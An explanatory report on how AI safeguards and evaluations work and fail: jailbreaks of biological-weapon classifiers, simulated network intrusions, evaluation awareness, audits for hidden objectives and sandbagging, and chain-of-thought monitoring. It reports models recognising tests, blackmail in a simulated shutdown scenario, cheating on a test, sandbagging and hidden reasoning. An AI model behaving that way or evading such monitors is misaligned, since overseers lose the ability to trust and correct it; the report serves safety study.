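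Governments test the filters too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic let the testers see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell how close each attempt came to succeeding, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only whether it was blocked. The company says ongoing access helps testers find more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would. According to thezvi, the UK institute has been much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, which is a good reason to have governments test filters rather than rely on a company's own testing.

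Until recently, the main evidence for a filter's strength was how many hours people had spent failing to break it. Automated attacks have made that evidence much weaker. UK AISI developed one that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, which people had attacked for over 3,700 hours with only one full success. The automated attack also beat an OpenAI input classifier, and it needed to know only whether each attempt had been blocked.

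Anthropic then compared its own automated attacker with people. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, it ran bounties on its biological-weapon classifiers. It gave the automated system the same eight questions and three generations of classifier, making 24 combinations. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and equalled it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

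This is partly good news for the defenders, who can now attack each new classifier before release and fix the weaknesses they find without waiting months for outsiders. A criminal with a similar system would have to run it through accounts that Anthropic can close. The comparison also doesn't measure what share of attacks the classifiers stop, because it includes only the best result for each question. Still, two days of computing are a much lower barrier than months of work by a skilled team. Anthropic itself says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

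### Scientists with something to hide

Tests that use known dangerous questions don't cover users whose purpose is unclear. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't allege that any of them meant harm. In all five cases, people got around the company's location restrictions, which shows how weak account checks can be on their own.

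In the first case, the biological classifier blocked a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread better and escape the immune system. The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does no business. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The filter had worked, but the operator then adapted the platform to send customers' biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

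The second case is more encouraging. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so all of it took place on the weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical.

In the third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, though anyone who knows which genes weaken a virus also knows which ones to preserve. The other two cases involved toxins that might become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic had built the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, so they let most of this work through by design.

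Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably identify an expert's intent, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities. Trusted access would help a great deal against impostors, but less against a real scientist at a real institute whose government has other plans for the results. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A company could have verified all their identities without learning about the weapons.

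False suspicion is also a danger. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Models that anyone can download

Almost every safeguard described so far runs on the developer's computers, but an open-weight model runs on the user's. Anyone who downloads it can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. They also don't need an account, and their use leaves no record for anyone to review. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies that people already have.

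In December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best public models by some months. They trail the strongest models by more, since leading companies keep some for internal use. A filter on a leading model therefore delays access to a dangerous ability. The length of the delay depends on how quickly open models catch up and what their developers remove. A few months can be valuable if governments and laboratories use them to prepare, but they are a poor reason to tell people that the danger has gone away.

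Copying can shorten the delay. In distillation, developers train one model on another's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing this to Claude without permission, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in making the accusation. But regardless of who is to blame, a model trained this way can learn the original model's abilities without acquiring its classifiers and account checks.

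Filtering the training data is one safeguard that remains when a model's file is copied. Before pre-training, a developer removes documents that would teach the model how to make a weapon. Someone who later strips out the model's refusals gains less, because the model never learned the missing facts. Filtering out this knowledge is easier than removing the causes of bad behaviour, since software can at least recognise a paper about virology.

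Data filtering has limits, though. A user can put the missing papers into the conversation or train the model on them, although a novice may not know which papers to look for. Removing too much also produces a model that can't help vaccine researchers. And a model that reasons well may work out some of what it never read. In its distillation research, Anthropic found that a student model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject, which suggests that general skill can make up for some missing facts. Filtering should therefore work best against novices using weaker models, and become less effective as open models get better at science.

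### When someone steals the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can use the model as freely as an open one. Theft could be worse than an open release in one respect, because defenders might not know that the thief has the model. It could also give an unreleased model to a single government or criminal group.

Anthropic says it aims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal its model weights. As thezvi points out, its security standard excludes attacks by nation states. That is a large exception, since states have the best hackers and are the most likely to have the laboratories and staff to use what they steal.

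By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, but it had postponed the matching physical security. It had also built a system to check that a model's outputs really come from a particular set of weights, which should make tampering easier to notice. Its wider programme of security improvements has a target date of July 2027, by which it hopes to complete "a strong majority" of the list. Yet it considers it plausible that its models could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, before that target date.

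### Materials, skill and time

Even with a chatbot's answer, an attacker needs materials, laboratory skill and months of work to infect anyone, with many chances to fail or attract attention. This is why the novices' flawed plans in Anthropic's early trial were somewhat reassuring, and why controls outside the model deserve as much attention as filters.

DNA synthesis screening is one such control. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Before filling an order, a company can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use. These checks work the same way whether the buyer got their instructions from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. But they protect the public only if suppliers apply them consistently, because a buyer rejected by one company can try another. The physician Céline Gounder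 argues that the five Claude cases expose gaps in DNA screening and in US federal rules for risky research (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*).

Physical controls also work better against some attackers than others. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. The analysts argue that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter. The Claude cases support this distinction. The bird flu researcher's group probably had samples of the virus, and the orthopoxvirus application described access to high-containment laboratories. AI may help people like these by saving them time or solving one stubborn problem.

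The remaining obstacles are less reassuring the more of them AI removes. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic estimates the risk of well-resourced groups developing new weapons by multiplying several probabilities. According to thezvi's account of the figures, each group has a 1 to 10% chance of attempting this, each attempt has a 1 to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and a finished weapon has a 5 to 20% chance of being used within a decade. Multiplying the top of each range gives 0.2% for one group, or about 2% for ten. Anthropic puts 2% per decade at the high end of its estimates.

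Thezvi objects that large states would be much more likely to attempt an attack if they expected to succeed, and that their chance of success depends on how much AI helps. An attacker might also be stuck on a single step, so one good answer could help more than AI does on average. Even if Anthropic's figures are right, most people would want somebody to reduce a 2% chance per decade of something much worse than COVID-19.

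## Can tests show that a model is safe?

Developers rely largely on tests to decide how strict a model's filters should be and who may use the model. The several kinds of test they use support different conclusions.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when asked. Testers give the model a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, and count how often it succeeds, usually with its safeguards off. Success is strong evidence of ability unless the model cheated, as METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the model may have had too little time or poor tools, or may have held back on purpose.

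A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Testers might give an agent an ordinary office task, leave a manager's password in a file and see whether the agent uses it. If it does, the model will break rules in at least some situations. If it doesn't, testers can conclude that the model behaves well in similar situations, but only by assuming that it acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

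Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra posed as people who didn't exist and slipped harmful code into mock open-source software. The 29.2% figure describes one set of simulations and is not an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary programming jobs.

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to defeat the safeguards by any method they can think of. The developer can try to fix any weakness they find, but failing to find one shows only that people with their skill and time didn't. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, held up far better against people than against an automated attack.

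With all these methods, people can usually learn more from a bad result than from a good one. One break-in proves that a model is capable of it, but a model that fails once may still be able to break in.

### Nine months of simulated break-ins

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

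Each challenge tests a particular skill, but a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system.

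Both ranges had a weak path built in for models to find. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security firm SpecterOps. It has no planted way in and follows many of the practices security experts recommend (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The simulated network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*).

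The table combines AISI's April and December results with those Shah (2026) reported in May in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

| Results published in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
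| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

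AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with either model, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states explicitly. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure ability, and it also shows what a criminal could do after stealing the weights or finding a good enough jailbreak.

The range also had no active defenders. In a real company, someone might notice an alarm and disconnect the intruder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the models a head start. The test is therefore weaker evidence about how well they could get into a network from outside, but it is still strong evidence that they could take over a hardened network once they had some access.

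An earlier test suggests that the missing defenders matter. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 51%, respectively. Defenders who responded to easily detected attacks might therefore have stopped some of the Astra runs.

Sol scored only slightly lower than Astra, 94% to 100%, but Sol never solved Zero Energy and Astra always did. A small difference in skill can produce a large difference in results over a long attack. If a model completes each step 94% of the time and can't retry, it gets through 32 steps in a row only 14% of the time. At 99% per step, it gets through 72% of the time. A new model can therefore score only slightly better than its predecessor on short tests and still be much more dangerous.

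Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, AISI published its 11 successes out of 11 with the same model against a hardened network. The targets were different, so both findings can be correct, but it would have been too optimistic to treat Irregular's finding as a general limit on the model.

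Test results also depend on how much computing power the model can use. In April, AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on a corporate range and an industrial one. Each time the computing budget grew by a given factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails a test might therefore succeed for a rich attacker with a larger computing budget.

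### The evaluation gap

Because of the evaluation gap, test results can overstate or understate what a model can do in real use. Tests are easier than real life when they have no defenders, or when they use planted flaws, which guarantee that there is something to find. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which every model scored near the maximum against a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero against a genuine, unseen flaw in a large production library. Zero Energy had no planted route, so the Astra models' success there suggests that this gap has since narrowed.

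Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Attackers may have better tools than the testers did, or build on somebody else's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model exploiting the progress another model had already made on the same target, saving time and money. A test that always starts with an untouched network would miss this.

Safeguards can also work in one product and fail in another. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for cybersecurity carried out the same task. A company that tests a chatbot and then puts the same model inside a programming tool needs to test it again.

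### When models recognise a test

Propensity evaluations assume that a model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. This assumption fails if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. It mistakes the rest for real work, in which it misbehaves 5% of the time. The testers will record a failure rate of 1%, but users will experience a rate of 5%.

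In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably better at this.

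Asking a model whether it is being tested may make it suspicious when it otherwise wouldn't be, so testers also count how often models raise the subject unprompted. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The model may have recognised a test more often than that, because it can do so without mentioning it. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so testers need to compare how it behaves when it is suspicious and when it isn't.

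One way to make a test more realistic is resampling, in which testers take a record of genuine work, stop it just before a risky decision and let the new model continue from there. The model then works with real files and a real user's untidy instructions instead of an invented company. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, its published account of the model's testing, includes one test of destructive behaviour based on resampling and another that uses a synthetic set-up. Anthropic also drew on reports from pilot use and on automated monitoring, which cover real work before general release.

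Another method is to change what the model believes about its graders, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. Training a model to stop mentioning tests would be worse than doing nothing, since it might still recognise them, and testers would lose their best warning.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

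Even if a model never recognised a test, a clean record would say less than people expect. Suppose the model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and testers run *n* independent tests. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became surprising, meaning that its chance fell below 5%. The limit is where

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

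Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

A model that fails once in 1,000 uses will pass 3,000 tests in a row about one time in twenty, so a clean record of that length doesn't rule out a failure rate that high. The right-hand column of the table applies each bound to a service with 10 million uses a day.

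| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The real rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the testers would need 30 million clean tests, as many as the service handles in three days. Whether 10,000 possible failures a day matter depends on the kind of failure. A company can tolerate that many slightly rude answers, but not that many answers that give real help to someone making a weapon.

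The same arithmetic shows why small tests are much better at finding danger than at showing safety. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy 12 times out of 12. The rule of three is rough for such small numbers, but the exact formula puts the upper bound on the model's failure rate at 22%. AISI could therefore conclude that the model would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. If a safeguard passed all 12 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

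All these bounds assume that the tests are a random sample of real use, but attackers don't choose their requests at random. If one wording in a billion got past a model's safeguards, thousands of random tests would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who found it could get past the safeguards almost every time and share the wording with others. Red-teaming is a better guide to this danger because it searches for weaknesses as an attacker would. But that search isn't random either, so nobody can use the formula to get a bound from hours of unsuccessful attacks.

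The tests must also be independent. A company can turn 30 scenarios into 3,000 tests by rewording each one a hundred times. But if the model handles every version of a scenario the same way, only 30 of the tests are independent, and the upper bound is about 10%.

Finally, the bound applies only to the model that was tested. Developers release new versions every few months and change the instructions, tools and filters around them more often. Each change might make the system safer or introduce a new failure, so the old count is weaker evidence about the new system. Rerunning the old tests only partly solves this problem, because if the developer has already used them to find and fix failures, the model may do better on them than in situations they don't cover.

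### Why abilities are getting harder to measure

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon. It gives a model tasks and records how long human experts take to do each one. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Finding it requires tasks that the model usually fails, and METR has been running out of them.

By March 2026 the estimates were already imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had often guessed how long people would take to do them. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* says that METR could establish only that the horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

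In June 2026 METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, and partly on weaknesses it observed itself, such as the model's choice of poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

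In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, along with more open-ended ones.

Calibrating long tasks takes a lot of expert time. If three experts each attempt 50 tasks that take 40 hours apiece, the work takes 6,000 hours, or about three years for one person working full time. Models also improve while testers are building the suite, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

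Open-ended tasks raise a different problem because no program can check the answers. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them clearly useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results are mildly reassuring about fully automated AI research, which needs good judgement as well as good code. But scoring such work takes experts' time, and experts can disagree about its quality.

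The latest models may therefore be improving fastest on tasks where testers can most easily see improvement. In its November summary, METR found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

When METR's own tasks can't answer the question, it has to rely on other evidence. Its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 was based mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR said it hadn't assessed the model's alignment or checked compliance with Anthropic's policy thresholds. Someone who hears that METR tested the model could easily assume it had done both.

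Benchmarks can also overstate progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Ordinary research is messier than a test, so this gap is a good reason to doubt forecasts that simply extend a benchmark's trend. The gap is less reassuring about hacking, because attackers can usually tell whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't.

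### What testing has achieved

The best defence of testing is that it has led developers to change their plans. In 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's weapons-related knowledge called for precautions and joined Anthropic and OpenAI in adding protections, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

Tests have kept models from the public. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in 2026 because of its hacking abilities, and Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that even some US government agencies lacked access. Testing also delayed the public release of GPT-5.6.

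In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety policy. It strengthened the model's safeguards before releasing it in September. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a new model before the company's own staff start using it.

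Anthropic responded similarly to the cyber results for Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that the company chose a wider safety margin, accepting that its classifiers would block some harmless work. Test results can also help people outside the company. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

Testing can cause harm, and the Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in a cyber test. Tests also protect people only if somebody acts on worrying results. Government agencies tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed reports, so anyone with enough computing power can now run the model.

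## Can developers see what a model is thinking and doing?

A test shows how a model behaved in a situation that somebody thought to set up. Developers can also gather evidence beyond the model's final answers by examining the numbers inside it, reading the reasoning it writes before answering, and logging what it does. "Thinking" here means the computation between a question and an answer, which developers can study without deciding whether models are conscious.

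A log of what a model did may not be enough to explain why it did it, as a case from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6 shows. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but Anthropic's testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked inside the model and found that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, then relied on that number more than on the tool's result. Signs of deception appeared only when it wrote the answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

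### Turning activations into words

As a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which hold what the model has worked out so far. Interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent and how the model uses them. It used to be very slow. In 2025 Anthropic said that people needed a few hours to understand the results of its method for tracing a model's computation on a prompt of a few dozen words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

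Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method for describing a model's activations in ordinary sentences. It uses three copies of the model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. The third, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation's numbers from that text alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the activation's information. Training therefore rewards the verbaliser for texts that produce accurate reconstructions.

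The researchers score the reconstructions with this formula:

score = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The verbaliser and reconstructor are first trained on summaries written by another Claude model, which brings their score to about 0.3 or 0.4. Full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula doesn't reward text for being readable or true. Some early runs that skipped the summaries produced garbled text even as their scores rose.

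The method helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the verbaliser's texts described the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They found the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. This suggested that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers then found such examples in the training data.

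The researchers also checked whether the descriptions matched something the model used. While Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, the verbaliser's text indicated that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the text to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

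The most useful discovery for safety so far is that a model can show signs of recognizing a test without saying so. Anthropic found such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming. The figure was 26% on a popular programming benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. These percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model knows it is being tested, because the method can miss awareness. In a blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the researchers had sampled only 50 points in each long response.

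The descriptions can also be wrong. In the rhyme example, the verbaliser quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers can catch such errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. They trust broad themes more than details, and they trust claims more when they recur at several points. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. Anthropic considers it impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training.

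In July 2026 Anthropic described the Jacobian lens, a tool that needs fewer resources and picks out single words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it estimates whether a slight change in the activations would make the model more likely to say that word later. The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude's unspoken thoughts* describes a simulated office in which Claude discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down. Before Claude had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", as well as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the signs of test awareness, blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

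The experiment doesn't establish that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked for a public review points out that the experiment may simply have made the model less likely to say words like "test", and that what the model says early in a response affects what it does later. The reviewer still expects that there is a real effect.

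### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can measure how well these tools work by hiding a flaw in a model and asking investigators to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic gave a model a secret aim and asked teams who didn't know what it was to find it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder version run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained two models to sandbag and three to perform normally, and gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages, as decoys. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, then another 80 in which it could also train them.

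In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questions a model and makes ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any is right. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same models in *Introspection Adapters* to test a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own unusual behaviour. They had trained these weights on hundreds of other models whose implanted behaviours they knew.

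The table also includes Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit, in which an AI investigator had to find the single motive behind dozens of a model's odd behaviours without access to that model's training data.

| Published | What was hidden | Investigators' tools | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Sandbagging | Transcripts, prompts and readings of activations | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
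| December 2025 | Sandbagging | The same, plus training | 2 of 5 |
| February 2026 | One of 14 behaviours | Conversation only | 35.5% |
| February 2026 | One of 14 behaviours | Best prompting tool | 58.0% |
| April 2026 | One of 14 behaviours | Introspection adapter | 59% |
| May 2026 | A motive | Other interpretability tools | Under 3% |
| May 2026 | A motive | Natural language autoencoder | 12 to 15% |

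Investigators in the sandbagging game did worse, on average, than random guessing. At first they missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. But in the same game, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance every time. This training sometimes improved normal models too, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may care more about removing sandbagging.

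In AuditBench, interpretability tools, which look inside the model, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models but often made results worse on the harder ones. The best tool simply tried a wide variety of prompts. The introspection adapter's lead may be small, because Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best method at 53%, while Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58% for their own best tool. In a separate trial on a model with a hidden motive, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 odd behaviours but never the motive that connected them.

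A newer technique looks for behaviours that a model already has but rarely shows. The auditor trains a small fraction of the model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour and sees how quickly the model learns it. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used this to distinguish all seven AuditBench models they tried from an ordinary model. The auditor has to suspect the behaviour in advance but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The researchers haven't yet compared the technique with others in a realistic audit.

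Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw, and an audit would find it 59% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.041 ÷ 0.941, or about 4%. That is a worthwhile improvement but far from ruling out a flaw, and the assumptions are generous. AuditBench investigators get ten guesses and know that every model has something to find, while an auditor of a real model may be looking for a flaw that nobody has imagined.

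### Reading a model's written reasoning

Modern models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question, because this improves their performance. This text can reveal intent that actions often leave unclear. An agent that deletes a log file might be freeing disk space or hiding a mistake. If it has just written that the reviewer mustn't see the error, hiding a mistake is the much likelier explanation. OpenAI said in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone.

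Nobody designed chains of thought as a safety measure, and they may not remain useful as one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls them a "new and fragile" opportunity.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways a model's written reasoning can fail to reflect its real computation and pairs each with a test. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint that changes the answer and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it. Or the model may need the extra computation that writing provides, while the words themselves mean little. To test for this, researchers can alter the text and see whether performance drops, as it should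 if the words matter. The exact wording may also carry a hidden code, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning should make the model do worse.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitors can't always rely on a model's written reasoning, even when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour.

Developers can make the problem worse through training. Penalising a model for writing "I'll cheat" may only teach it to leave out the sentence, just as penalising crude cheats can encourage disguised ones. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other causes, including graders that are accidentally shown the reasoning when they should score only the answer. Rewards that don't match the developer's real goal can also make reasoning less informative, so better graders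 would help with both monitoring and reward hacking.

How much developers can see also depends on the model's design. Some research models do much or all of their reasoning in activations, without turning it into words. That could make them faster and more capable, which gives companies a reason to adopt the design. Davies and Bearman note media reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets it do more reasoning before it has to write anything. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the reports.

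OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) described models' inability to control their written reasoning as reassuring, since a model without that control will have trouble hiding anything in it. That reassurance ended about six months later with GPT-6 Astra, which, according to Forkast, scored 60.9% for this kind of control, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how much incriminating information the reasoning contains when the model misbehaves. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra scored significantly lower than Sol on this measure at most lengths of output.

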